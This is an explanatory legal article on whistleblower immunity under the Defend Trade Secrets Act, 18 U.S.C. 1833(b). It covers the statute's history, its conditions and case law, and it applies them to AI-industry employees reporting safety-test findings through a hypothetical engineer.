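# Whistleblower immunity under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b)

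## What does the immunity protect a person from?

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA) is a United States statute that lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court when somebody wrongfully takes, uses or reveals the secret. Its whistleblower immunity, in section 1833(b) of title 18 of the U.S. Code, protects a person from liability under federal or state trade-secret law for certain disclosures. The immunity covers a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also covers a person who includes the secret in a court filing under seal, which means the public cannot read it.

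The immunity protects whistleblowers only from liability under trade-secret law, and they can easily face other kinds of legal trouble at the same time. Its value depends on the consequences they would otherwise face under trade-secret law.

### What counts as a trade secret

Nearly any kind of information can qualify as a trade secret. Section 1839 of Title 18, *Definitions* (2021), covers financial, business, scientific, technical, economic and engineering information in any form, including formulas, prototypes and computer code, if it meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must have actual or potential economic value because other people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

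No government office examines or registers trade secrets, so it is often uncertain whether something qualifies until a court decides. A trade secret can last as long as its owner keeps it secret, while a patent lasts about 20 years and requires the inventor to publish the invention. *An Introduction to Trade Secrets Law in the United States* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) lists examples of reasonable measures, including need-to-know access, secure computer networks and nondisclosure agreements (NDAs), in which employees promise not to share confidential information.

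Reasonable secrecy measures need not be strict. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury tried Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, for stealing documents about the chips and software Google uses to train large AI models. Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets. *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of them, some had no confidentiality notice, and some of the contents were already public in patents. The jury still convicted Ding on all seven theft counts.

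An AI developer's obvious candidates for trade secrets are a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model) and the data, training methods and code used to produce them. Law360's *The Pros And Cons Of Protecting AI As Trade Secrets* (2024) lists weights, parameters and training datasets. Courts have settled little of this so far, and the law firm DLA Piper expects disputes over whether weights and selections of training data qualify.

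A company may treat as a trade secret information that its competitors publish. When California began to require developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training datasets, Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state, arguing that the datasets and their usage were trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries, as Julius Hattingh of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, pointed out. In March 2026 a judge refused to halt the law during the case because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, as Brittain (2026) reported in *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*. An employee therefore cannot always tell from the type of document whether it contains trade secrets.

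Unpublished safety-test results are the type of information that matters most for whistleblowers, and it is hard to say whether they are trade secrets. A full test report probably qualifies, because it usually describes how the testers got past the model's safeguards and which fixes failed, and those details could save a competitor time and money. A bare finding, such as that the model gives useful help to someone who wants to culture a pathogen, is more doubtful. Keeping it secret mostly spares the developer embarrassment, and the definition of a trade secret depends on whether other people could get economic value from the information. An employee could therefore argue that such a finding is not a trade secret. But the finding and the methods tend to be in the same file, and a person deciding whether to send that file to a regulator has to assume that the company will claim all of it.

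### When disclosure is misappropriation

Misappropriation is the legal term for wrongfully acquiring, disclosing or using another's trade secret. The Code calls wrongful methods of acquisition, such as hacking, bribery or copying a hard drive without permission, "improper means". The definition expressly excludes reverse engineering (working out a secret by taking the product apart) and independent discovery, both of which are lawful.

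A whistleblower has usually learned the secret because her job required it. Under the definition of misappropriation, she misappropriates it if she discloses it without the owner's consent when she knows, or has reason to know, that she acquired it under a duty to keep it secret. She need not have stolen, sold or gained anything, and her reasons do not matter. Whistleblowers need an exception because the definition, on its face, covers an engineer who emails a confidential test report containing trade secrets to a federal agency in the belief that her employer is breaking the law.

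### The owner's lawsuit

Section 1836 (*Civil proceedings*) lets the owner of a trade secret sue for misappropriation if the secret concerns something that is used, or meant to be used, in trade between states or with other countries. Any commercial AI model meets that test. The owner has three years to sue from when it discovered the misappropriation or should have discovered it.

The court can order the defendant to stop, and it can award money for the owner's actual loss plus any gain to the defendant not already counted in that loss. It can instead set a reasonable royalty, roughly what a licence would have cost. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the judge may add exemplary damages, which punish the defendant, of up to twice that award, and may order the defendant to pay the owner's legal fees. An owner who proves a loss of $2 million could therefore collect up to $6 million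 before fees. In extraordinary circumstances, a judge may send federal officers to seize property before the defendant has heard of the case. However, an injunction may not keep a person out of a new job merely because of what she knows.

A trade secret owner can often bring both federal and state claims over the same disclosure, because the DTSA did not replace state trade secret laws. Almost every state has adopted a version of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model statute from 1979. As of January 2023, the exceptions were North Carolina, which had a similar statute, and New York, where the rules came from judges' decisions.

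Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* described trade-secret litigation as a tool AI companies use against both competitors and former employees, in a field where engineers are scarce and other intellectual-property protection is thin. In June 2026, however, a federal judge dismissed, for the second time and with no further chance to amend, xAI's claim that OpenAI had poached its staff to get source code and other secrets. Judge Rita Lin held that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). That defence helps a company accused of obtaining secrets through its new hires, but it would do little for an individual who has plainly handed over a document, because the owner can already show the disclosure.

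### The two crimes

Congress also created two crimes of trade-secret theft, both in the chapter that contains the immunity. Both cover copying or downloading a secret without authorisation as well as passing it on, and both extend to attempts and conspiracies. They differ in what the defendant must have intended or known.

Theft of trade secrets under section 1832 carries a maximum of 10 years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. Economic espionage under section 1831 carries a maximum of 15 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million. For that offence, prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended or knew that it would benefit a foreign government, a body that government controls, or one of its agents. They do not have to prove economic benefit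 or injury.

The jury convicted Ding on seven counts each of economic espionage and trade secret theft. On 20 August 2026 the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts and left the theft counts standing (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Both sets of counts involved the same documents and copying, but the espionage counts lacked evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. Chhabria wrote that Ding had, at most, "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). Ding was sentenced on 1 September to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade…*, 2026) and is appealing.

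Neither crime fits a whistleblower well. Someone who reports fraud to a regulator is not normally trying to enrich anybody, and so usually lacks the intent that section 1832 requires. A report to a foreign regulator is riskier, because a prosecutor could argue that the reporter knew it would benefit a foreign government. The plaintiff in a civil suit does not have to prove either kind of intent, so in practice the immunity probably matters most there, even though it also covers criminal liability.

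### What section 1833(b) contains

The provision grants immunity for confidential reports and sealed court filings, and courts read the conditions on each closely. An employee who sues for retaliation may also give the secret to their own attorney and use it in the case, as long as they file it under seal and otherwise disclose it only under a court order. Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements, and an employer that fails to do so cannot collect exemplary damages or attorney's fees from the employee it did not inform. The provision does not excuse other unlawful acts, such as breaking into files.

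The immunity applies to state claims as well as federal ones. Section 1838 generally leaves every other legal remedy for misappropriation in place, but it makes an exception for section 1833(b). Without that exception, an owner whose federal claim failed because of the immunity could have brought the same complaint under state law.

### Immunity, job protection and unenforceable contracts

A whistleblower can have three separate legal protections. Immunity defeats a claim that she misappropriated a trade secret. An anti-retaliation law lets her sue an employer that punishes her for reporting. A rule that makes a contract unenforceable stops the employer from holding her to a promise to stay silent.

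Ruth, a hypothetical safety engineer, works for an AI developer. The company advertises that its model passed a particular safety test, but Ruth has the internal report showing that the model failed. She suspects that the advertisement breaks her state's consumer-protection law, so she sends the report in confidence only to the state attorney general's office.

If the report contains trade secrets and the company sues Ruth for misappropriation, she is immune whether the claim is under the DTSA or state trade-secret law.

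If the company fires Ruth, section 1833(b) gives her no way to get her job back or recover her pay. Its passage on retaliation lawsuits governs how a person with a retaliation claim may use the secret in court, but the claim itself has to come from another law. For most private-sector workers, no federal statute provides one. As the Institute for Law & AI explains in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, Congress has protected workers in particular industries and on particular subjects, such as railroad safety and food, and left the rest to the states. If Ruth works in California, Labor Code section 1102.5 forbids her employer to retaliate against her for reporting a violation of law to a government agency, and she can sue. In a state with a weaker statute, she may have only the judge-made rule against firings that offend "public policy", and its reach is hard to predict.

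The immunity is worded to cover trade-secret law, and contracts are a separate source of liability. Say that Ruth signed an NDA under which she forfeits her shares in the company if she discloses any internal document, and the company now refuses to hand them over. That is a contract dispute. Such terms can reach far beyond trade secrets. In 2024 news broke that OpenAI had required departing employees to accept broad nondisclosure and non-disparagement terms or lose equity they had already earned. The terms would have barred even criticism based on public facts. OpenAI apologised and promised to drop them. A few statutes address such contracts directly. Under 18 U.S.C. 1514A, which protects people who report securities fraud, no agreement can waive the employee's rights. Ruth's complaint is about advertising, so that statute may well not help her. A court might still refuse to enforce the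 NDA on public-policy grounds, but she has to decide whether to send the report before she can find out.

An employee can also be protected from retaliation but not from a trade secret suit. Suppose Ruth works in Illinois and the advertisement is honest. The model has a dangerous capability, the company sells it anyway, and no law forbids the sale. Illinois protects employees who disclose, in good faith, an activity of their employer that poses a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, whether or not it is illegal. If the company fires Ruth for reporting the danger to a state agency, she has a claim. If it sues her over the trade secrets in her report, she has no immunity under section 1833(b), because she suspects no violation of law. Even if a judge struck down her NDA, the company could still pursue its misappropriation claim, because under the federal definition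 a duty of secrecy can arise from the circumstances in which a person learned the secret.

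## Why did Congress create it, and what did it replace?

### The law before 2016

If Ruth had sent her test report to the state attorney general in 2015, she would have committed no federal crime, but her employer could still have sued her. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which created the two trade-secret crimes, already exempted reports of suspected violations of law to a federal, state or local government body with lawful authority over the violation. A state attorney general who enforces consumer-protection law would have met that condition. The old wording still appears in the U.S. Code's notes to section 1833.

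The exemption was of little use in civil cases because it applied only to the Act, a federal criminal statute. Until 2016, trade secret owners had no general right to sue for misappropriation in federal court, so they sued under state law, where the exemption was not a defense.

A whistleblower facing a state claim had to rely on a public-policy exception that judges had developed, and its scope was uncertain. Peter Menell, the Berkeley law professor who proposed the immunity, quotes the standard statement of the exception in *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). That statement comes from the Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition, a 1995 summary of judge-made law, which he cites as section 39, comment c. Under that passage, the result depends on the circumstances of each case, including the kind of information, how the person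 got it and the purpose of the disclosure.

Such a test gives little help to someone deciding whether to send a file, though it may produce fair results in court. Some courts also expected whistleblowers to show they had handed over only relevant information. Without legal training, Ruth would have had to guess which pages of the test report a judge would later consider relevant.

### What the new text changed

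The 2016 Act removed the old exemption and put the immunity in its place.

| | Exemption, 1996–2016 | Immunity, since May 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Liability it removes | Liability under the Economic Espionage Act | Criminal and civil liability under federal and state trade-secret law |
| Who may receive the secret | A government body with lawful authority over the violation | Any federal, state or local official, or an attorney |
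| Purpose | Reporting a suspected violation | Solely reporting or investigating a suspected violation |
| Confidentiality | No condition | Disclosure must be in confidence |
| Court filings | No provision | Covered if under seal |
| Who can rely on it | Anyone who reports | An individual |

The extension to state law was probably the most important addition. A separate amendment in the same Act made section 1833 limit private lawsuits too, so even the old exemption would have blocked a claim under the new federal statute if the report went to the right agency, but it would not have blocked a state claim.

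The immunity also covers a person who reports to the wrong agency. Ruth does not have to work out whether her state's attorney general or the Federal Trade Commission is responsible for misleading claims about software, because she can report to any government official.

In other respects the new text is stricter. The old wording exempted an engineer who described a trade secret at a public hearing of the responsible agency, but she would now fail the "in confidence" condition. The old wording also had no test of motive, so it exempted an employee who reported a fraud partly to gain an advantage in a pay dispute. The word "solely" now puts her protection in doubt. An organisation that passes documents to a regulator may also have lost its exemption, because the immunity covers only individuals.

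In theory, then, the 2016 Act exposed to federal prosecution a few people whom the 1996 Act had spared. The loss is probably small compared with the gain, since neither federal crime covers what a typical whistleblower does.

### Menell's argument

Menell (2017), whose proposal was behind the new conditions, noted in *Tailoring a Public Policy Exception to Trade Secret Protection* that nearly every business makes its staff sign NDAs and return confidential documents when they leave. He did not want to abolish these agreements, because a company that let its employees talk freely could lose its trade secrets and might also break privacy law. But the agreements can also discourage the people best placed to expose illegal activity from reporting it.

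That is a problem for the government because it relies on insiders to report wrongdoing. The False Claims Act, which penalises fraud against the government, lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and receive a share of the money recovered. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulate financial markets, pay rewards for information that leads to successful cases. It would be odd if a person could be paid under federal law for providing information and be liable under state law for the same disclosure.

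Menell described the whistleblower's position as a catch-22. Whistleblowers often could not tell whether what they had seen was illegal without showing documents to a lawyer. If the documents contained trade secrets, showing them to the lawyer was a disclosure without the owner's consent, so whistleblowers had to risk a lawsuit to find out whether they had anything to report.

His solution was to let her share the secret only with a "trusted intermediary", someone who already has a duty to keep it. Lawyers owe their clients confidentiality, federal and state laws require officials to protect trade secrets, and a court can seal a filing. The company's legitimate interest is in keeping the secret from competitors. Since they never see it, the company should lose only the ability to hide a violation of law.

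Menell modeled his protections for whistleblowers on existing state laws, SEC regulations and the whistleblower provisions of HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. He also drew on the government's own rules for handling trade secrets and on the protective orders judges use to keep evidence confidential.

He considered the risk of leaks and conceded that the approach is limited when the intermediary is not trustworthy. A careless official might leak a secret and harm the company. An agency might also be involved in the wrongdoing or ignore the report, leaving the whistleblower with few options. She can try another official or a lawyer, but the immunity will not cover her if she sends the file to a journalist instead.

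Menell wanted an immunity because he thought a defence would come too late. Even a whistleblower who is certain to win may stay silent if she first has to pay to defend a lawsuit and put her career at risk. He later criticised the first court to apply the provision for treating it as only a defence. His proposal that NDAs prominently mention the exception became the notice requirement.

It is hard to say how often companies sued whistleblowers over trade secrets. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group that supported the amendment, said that such counter-suits "were becoming a favorite tool" for silencing people (Wilmoth, 2016, *Whistleblowers Win Big in the Defend Trade Secrets Act*). The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills, concluded from the available literature that trade secret owners had brought few of these suits. The office only had to decide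 whether the immunity would cost companies more than $154 million in a year, so it did not need a precise count.

The two statements are compatible if companies mostly made threats, because a threat that works leaves no court record. Menell's argument depends on how many people kept quiet. Counting lawsuits cannot measure that, so his argument is difficult to test.

### How the provision became law

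Congress wrote most of the DTSA for companies that own trade secrets. Senator Chris Coons of Delaware first proposed a federal civil claim in 2011, after DuPont, a major employer in his state, had accused a Korean firm of taking the technology for its next generation of Kevlar fibre. That proposal failed, as did bills in 2012 and 2014. In July 2015 Coons and Senator Orrin Hatch introduced the bill that eventually passed, with support from companies such as Boeing, IBM and Pfizer. *Toward a Federal Jurisprudence of Trade Secret Law* (Sandeen and Seaman, 2017) reports that one industry coalition spent at least $1.25 million on the effort.

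Sandeen and Seaman were among the law professors who opposed the bill. According to the two, the professors objected mainly to the power to seize property without warning, the effect on employees who change jobs, and the cost and inconsistency of adding a federal claim to the state ones.

The whistleblower provision was a late addition to the bill. Menell circulated a draft of his article in late 2015, and the offices of Senators Charles Grassley and Patrick Leahy contacted him. Grassley, a Republican, chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, and Leahy was its senior Democrat. They offered the immunity as an amendment on 28 January 2016, and the committee accepted it by voice vote without objection. Congress enacted the immunity word for word as they had proposed it.

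Grassley said at the time that the amendment would ensure that whistleblowers "won't be slapped with allegations of trade secret theft when responsibly exposing misconduct". Leahy said whistleblowers needed ways to come forward without fear of intimidation or retaliation. When the bill reached the full Senate, Grassley added that whistleblowers help the government recover taxpayers' money and that the public has an interest in letting them disclose "waste, fraud, and abuse", according to the Congressional Record's *Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2015* (2016). Waste and abuse are not always illegal, so this aim was somewhat broader than the text, which requires a suspected violation of law.

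The Senate passed the bill on 4 April 2016 by 87 votes to 0. The House followed on 27 April by 410 to 2, under a procedure it typically uses for uncontroversial bills, and President Obama signed the Act on 11 May.

Because the provision was uncontroversial, Congress left courts little explanation of it. The committee held its only hearing on the bill on 2 December 2015, eight weeks before the whistleblower amendment, and no witness ever testified publicly about the amendment's text. Sandeen and Seaman point out that this removed the chance to find and fix ambiguities. Congress did not define "in confidence" or "solely", although a whistleblower who misjudges either term loses the immunity.

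The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016* (2016) does not settle whether the immunity covers a whistleblower with mixed motives. It summarises the immunity twice, omitting the word "solely" both times. A whistleblower with mixed motives could cite this as a sign that the senators gave the word little weight. Her employer could reply that the word appears in the statute, which courts generally give priority over a committee's summary.

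The same document is inconsistent about state law. The committee states that the Act does not pre-empt or affect state trade-secret laws, but the Congressional Budget Office, in a letter printed a few pages later, states that the bill would pre-empt state laws on the liability of individuals who disclose trade secrets to officials. The budget office was right about the immunity, which expressly covers liability under state trade-secret law.

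On one point the committee was clear. It stressed that the immunity covers only the act of disclosure.

### "Narrow, but potentially useful"

David Levine, another law professor who opposed the bill, was surprised and pleased to find the whistleblower provision in the revised version. In Freedom to Tinker's *The Defend Trade Secrets Act and Whistleblowers*, written before the bill became law, he called the provision "narrow, but potentially useful", though he still wanted Congress to scrap the bill.

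Levine's first concern was that the provision does not appear to cover disclosures to the press or the public. He wrote that the press is often the first and only route to important information about powerful institutions. The committee said that the Act should not restrict the press's rights under the First Amendment, and it cited *Bartnicki v. Vopper*, a 2001 Supreme Court decision that protects journalists who publish information somebody else obtained illegally. A newspaper that published Ruth's test report might therefore escape liability, but Ruth would have no immunity for supplying it.

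Levine also questioned whether agencies always want trade-secret information or will act on it. Menell's scheme depends on both, because an intermediary who keeps the secret and does nothing protects only the company. Levine had served on a group that advised North Carolina on trade secrets in hydraulic fracturing, which extracts oil and gas by injecting fluid into rock. Against his advice, the state made it a crime to reveal those secrets.

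Menell and Levine disagree less than it may seem. Menell wanted to help law enforcement without harming trade secret owners, and a confidential channel to officials is a sensible way to do that. Levine was more concerned with whether the public can find out what companies and governments are doing, and a confidential channel does little for that unless the officials who receive the information respond.

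Levine's remaining doubts were about the limits of the wording. The immunity does not cover the broader category of "confidential information", and he feared that the clause on other unlawful acts could "swallow the entire rule" if employers used access restrictions to invoke it. He also noted that the provision apparently does not protect a person who discloses secrets to show that the law itself is misguided or unjust. His example was the Panama Papers, a leak of records about offshore companies that drew attention to how much of the conduct was legal. Someone who gave a legislator similar records in confidence to argue for changing the law would have no immunity under section 1833(b) unless she also suspected a violation of existing law.

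## To whom, how and why must a secret be disclosed?

The usual route to immunity is a confidential report to an official or an attorney. The report must meet every condition, so one made to the wrong person does not qualify even if it is kept confidential. A person can instead disclose the secret in a court filing under seal, for which the statute sets almost no other conditions. Because Congress left the key words undefined, the statute's wording is still the best guide on many points.

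### "An individual"

The immunity covers "an individual", including former staff and people who never worked for the company that owns the secret. The word "employee" matters only for the rules on notice, where it includes contractors and consultants.

Michael Pircio worked for Clearsulting, a consultancy that tested computer controls at FirstEnergy, an Ohio company. In the summer of 2020, prosecutors indicted the speaker of the Ohio House in a scandal involving a former FirstEnergy subsidiary. Clearsulting fired Pircio that July, and the two companies alleged that he then downloaded 57 confidential FirstEnergy files. He gave files to a lawyer, who passed them to the SEC. In *FirstEnergy Corp. et al v. Pircio* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio held him immune from the trade-secret claims under both federal and Ohio law.

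The immunity protects an "individual", which probably excludes organisations. The chapter's criminal sections set separate penalties for "any organization", so Congress knew how to mention organisations. In *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012), the Supreme Court read "individual" in a statute on torture to mean only human beings. The Senate Judiciary Committee wrote that the immunity covers "anyone who discloses" a secret in the listed circumstances, but that is weak support for reading "individual" more broadly.

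Suppose a developer hires an outside firm to test its model, and the firm finds evidence of fraud. The firm probably has no immunity if it reports the fraud to a regulator under its own name, but a tester at the firm who makes the report is immune. The statute's text does not settle whether the developer could then sue the firm for what its tester did.

A similar gap affects lawyers. In *Deterring Corporate Fraud from the Inside* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016), Menell wrote that companies were suing whistleblowers' attorneys as well as whistleblowers. He wanted to protect attorneys who pass evidence to the government. A lawyer who sends the file to an agency in confidence seems to be safe, because she is an individual disclosing a secret to an official. Her law firm is not an individual, so a company might sue the firm instead.

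### "A Federal, State, or local government official"

Agency staff are the easy case, and any agency will do, so Ruth could even go to her city's own lawyers. An employer might object that a junior investigator, or the clerk who opens the post, is not an "official". But the statute covers disclosure made "either directly or indirectly", which mostly resolves that objection because the clerk receives the file on behalf of an official. That wording would help less with a professor at a state university, who works for the state but whom few people would call a government official.

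The statute's wording also covers members of Congress. A senator is a federal government official in any ordinary sense, and giving the file to an aide who accepts it for the senator is an indirect disclosure to the senator. An employer could cite the *Defend Trade Secrets Bill* (2016) in the Congressional Record, where Senator Leahy, one of the provision's two sponsors, described the provision as protecting disclosures "to law enforcement or an attorney", which would leave out most of Congress. But the statute uses the broader word "official", and a court should follow the statute.

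The greater difficulty with Congress is keeping the information confidential. Menell argued that officials can be trusted because the law punishes them if they leak. But the Constitution protects members of Congress from legal liability for what they say in legislative proceedings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting and put them in its record. The Supreme Court later held that neither he nor his aide could be questioned about the meeting. A senator could make Ruth's test report public in the same way, so she would be wise to get the office's written agreement to keep the file confidential before she sends it.

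The immunity almost certainly doesn't cover disclosures to foreign regulators. "Federal, State, or local" refers to levels of US government, and Congress wrote "foreign government" elsewhere in the same chapter when it meant one. This matters to AI developers' staff because the European Union has its own AI law and its own office to enforce it. An engineer who thinks her employer is breaking European law could report it to the only body able to act and still have no immunity. She could instead give the file to a US official. Even if that official shares it with a European counterpart, her own disclosure went to an official the statute covers.

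It is less clear how broadly "indirectly" applies when the go-between is a private person. Pircio's files reached the SEC through a lawyer, who is a permitted recipient anyway. Suppose Ruth gives her report to a friend who promises to take it to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). On a literal reading, she has disclosed the secret to an official indirectly.

There are two arguments against Ruth. If any messenger counted, Congress had less reason to list attorneys separately, although the attorney clause also protects someone who takes advice and never reports. And Menell's scheme depends on intermediaries who already owe a duty of secrecy, which a friend does not. Ruth might win if her friend delivered the report in a sealed envelope without reading it. But if the friend read the report, kept a copy and took a month to think about it, I would not expect a court to call that an indirect report.

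### "An attorney"

An employee's own lawyer plainly qualifies, and the employee can consult one before deciding whether to report anything, because the immunity covers disclosures made to investigate a violation as well as to report one. The provision on retaliation suits uses the phrase "the attorney of the individual", while the main immunity uses only "an attorney", which suggests that the lawyer need not represent the employee. The immunity would then protect a person who shows the file to a lawyer at a first meeting, even if the lawyer declines the case.

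It also covers lawyers at nonprofits. Leahy named two, the Project on Government Oversight and the Government Accountability Project, as supporters of the provision. Ruth could send her report to a lawyer at a group like these without becoming a client. The group's campaigners and policy researchers are not attorneys, though, so she should write to a named lawyer rather than the general tip line. A paralegal who handles the file for that lawyer probably raises no problem.

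It is less clear whether a lawyer may show the secret to a technical expert, because the statute covers disclosure to officials and attorneys and does not mention experts. For example, a lawyer who receives a report on whether a model helps people to culture pathogens may not understand it and want to show it to a biologist. She can argue that an expert who works under her direction and has signed a confidentiality agreement is part of her own investigation. A cautious lawyer would first see how far she can get with the technical details removed.

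Company counsel is an attorney too, but an employee who discloses a secret to the company's lawyer seldom needs immunity. Disclosure counts as misappropriation only if made "without express or implied consent", and a company that employs lawyers to hear complaints has normally consented to its staff talking to them. Her concern should instead be that company counsel acts for the company and may be the person who investigates her.

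Read literally, "an attorney" even includes a lawyer who works for a competitor of the trade secret's owner. A court would surely try to avoid that result, and it could do so by holding that a disclosure to that lawyer is not made "in confidence," because the lawyer owes loyalty to the competitor.

### "In confidence"

A complaint to a government agency is not automatically made in confidence. In *1-800 Remodel v. Bodor*, a California case, an employee forwarded confidential documents to her personal email account after learning that the company was investigating whether she had overstated her hours. She later complained to the state board that licenses contractors. According to *How Safe Is That Harbor?* (Taylor and Stein, 2019), the judge could not tell from the company's court complaint whether she had complained to the board "in confidence", and declined to find her immune at that stage.

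Agencies use the word "confidential" in a way that can mislead whistleblowers. The SEC takes confidential tips and, as the National Whistleblower Center explains, lets people stay anonymous if a lawyer represents them. Those rules protect the whistleblower's identity, while the immunity concerns the secrecy of the information disclosed. An engineer who anonymously posts a test report to a public comment page has still disclosed the secret to the public.

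It is also unclear whether "in confidence" applies to disclosures to attorneys. The Ohio court paraphrased the provision as covering disclosure to an attorney or, in confidence, to an official. Others apply the condition to both. The question rarely matters, because lawyers normally have to keep what clients and prospective clients tell them confidential.

A careful discloser can do a good deal to show confidence:

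- She marks every file as containing trade secrets and asks in a covering letter for confidential treatment. The committee wrote that the Act does not affect lawful disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request agency records. Agencies can withhold trade secrets from such requests, but somebody has to notice that the file contains them.
- She writes to a named person through a secure channel.
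- She names the suspected violation in the same letter. In *Unum Group v. Loftus*, a Massachusetts case about an insurance manager who gave company papers to his lawyer, the judge found it unclear which violation he was investigating, according to *Defend Trade Secrets Act First Claim Tossed Based on Whistleblower Immunity* (2018).
- She keeps a list of what she sent, to whom and when.

A record of this kind helped Pircio. His lawyer had written to Clearsulting that Pircio had shared documents only with counsel and, through counsel, with government officials. The companies attached that letter to their own complaint, and the court relied on it.

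The statute does not require a whistleblower to send only relevant pages, but she should be selective, because any unrelated page can raise doubts about her purpose. If she meets the statute's conditions and the official then leaks the file, she should keep her immunity, since the confidentiality condition concerns how she made the disclosure.

### "Solely"

Most whistleblowers have more than one motive. Taylor and Stein, lawyers who advise employers, point out that some hope for money and others are angry at being ignored, demoted or fired. A person who brings a successful case under the False Claims Act can receive up to a third of what the government recovers. Taylor and Stein recommend that companies aggressively test every element of the immunity.

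The whistleblower's best answer is that immunity depends on the purpose of the disclosure, not the motive behind it. Ruth may report her employer because she is furious about her bonus, but if she only sends the file to the attorney general as evidence of false advertising, the disclosure still has one purpose. The Ohio court took roughly this view. FirstEnergy and Clearsulting argued that Pircio's motives were not entirely pure, and the judge replied that this made no difference when they had not alleged that he disclosed the files more widely than the statute allows.

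Immunity is easier to defend for a whistleblower who hopes for a reward than for one who acts on a grudge. Excluding everyone who hopes to be paid would deny immunity to the people whom the federal reward programmes try to recruit. A reward also depends on the report, so a person who wants the reward has a reason to report.

A grudge can become a separate purpose if the employee uses the file as leverage, for example by offering to keep quiet in return for a better severance payment. A judge who learns of that offer may doubt everything she says about her later report. Seeking legal advice about her own position raises a milder version of the problem. Menell reported in the CLS Blue Sky Blog that Timothy Loftus, the Unum manager, gave the papers to his lawyer to analyze his "legal position vis a vis his employer" as well as the company's compliance with a regulatory settlement. A strict reader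 could call that two purposes. But people thinking about reporting their employer need to know what may happen to them, and it would be strange if they lost the immunity by asking.

The most dangerous motive to mix with reporting is a wish to change policy, and it is probably common among people who worry about AI. Suppose Ruth sends the file to a senator with a letter that describes the false advertisement and then argues for mandatory testing of all large models. She is now using the file both as evidence of a violation and to argue for a new law. Her employer would argue, with some force, that she did not disclose it solely to report a suspected violation. She can avoid this problem by sending the file with a report that covers only the advertisement, and arguing for legislation separately without disclosing any secrets.

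A whistleblower's later use of the secret also matters. In *Sorensen v. Polukoff*, a Utah case that the Ohio court discussed, the judge protected the disclosure of medical business information to counsel and the Department of Justice, but not its alleged use to solicit patients and encourage malpractice suits. On that approach, the court considers each disclosure or use separately, and a later wrong does not undo an earlier, proper report. The judge in *Unum* was less generous and asked whether Loftus planned to use the papers for anything else. Courts have also differed on who must prove the purpose of a disclosure.

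### A court filing under seal

The sealed-filing route protects a person who discloses a secret in a complaint, or in any other paper she files under seal in a lawsuit or "other proceeding". Its text does not include the word "solely" or mention a suspected violation of law. An engineer who sues over an unpaid bonus can use this route if she needs to describe secret work to prove that she earned it. A defendant can use it too. Leahy said the provision was meant for "whistleblowers or other litigants", which fits the broad wording.

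A whistleblower who discloses a trade secret in a court filing must file it under seal. Courts usually presume that the public may read court filings, so she has to ask the judge for permission to seal. Many courts let her lodge the document provisionally under seal while the judge decides. If the judge refuses, she should be ready to withdraw the document or black out the secret. Sealing is easier for whistleblowers who sue under the False Claims Act, because that statute requires them to file the complaint under seal and keep it from the defendant while the government investigates.

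"Other proceeding" may not cover private arbitration, which many employees have agreed to use instead of court. An arbitration is a proceeding in ordinary speech, but the section's heading refers to "a court filing" and the committee's summary to "a judicial proceeding". An arbitrator may also have no formal system for sealing documents. An employee in arbitration would do better to ask for a written confidentiality order before disclosing the secret there, and to rely on the attorney clause for whatever she gives her own lawyer.

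Another gap concerns evidence that the two sides exchange before trial, which they do not normally file with the court. In *Christian v. Lannett*, a dismissed manager sued her former employer for discrimination. She gave her lawyer more than 22,000 pages of company documents, which the lawyer produced to the other side, according to Foley & Lardner's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Immunization for Whistleblowers*. The company counterclaimed for misappropriation. The court found her immune, and Winston & Strawn's *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act* explains that the court relied on the attorney clause and on the fact that she had disclosed the documents under a court order. The Ohio court later thought the case had "limited application, at best". Still, the case suggests that a person's own discrimination claim can count as investigating a violation of law.

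The seal also protects the owner. Under section 1835(b), a court may not order disclosure of information that the owner says is a trade secret until the owner has had a chance to explain, under seal, why it should stay confidential.

### Retaliation suits

Subsection (b)(2) lets a person suing over retaliation use the secret in her case, but she may not disclose it outside sealed filings without a court order. Her lawyer should therefore get an order before showing the secret to an expert or a witness.

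Much of subsection (b)(2) overlaps with the main immunity, but it also allows a worker to use a secret in her lawsuit. The main immunity covers only disclosure, while misappropriation also includes "use". A worker uses a secret document when she argues from it in court, questions witnesses about it and bases her damages claim on it.

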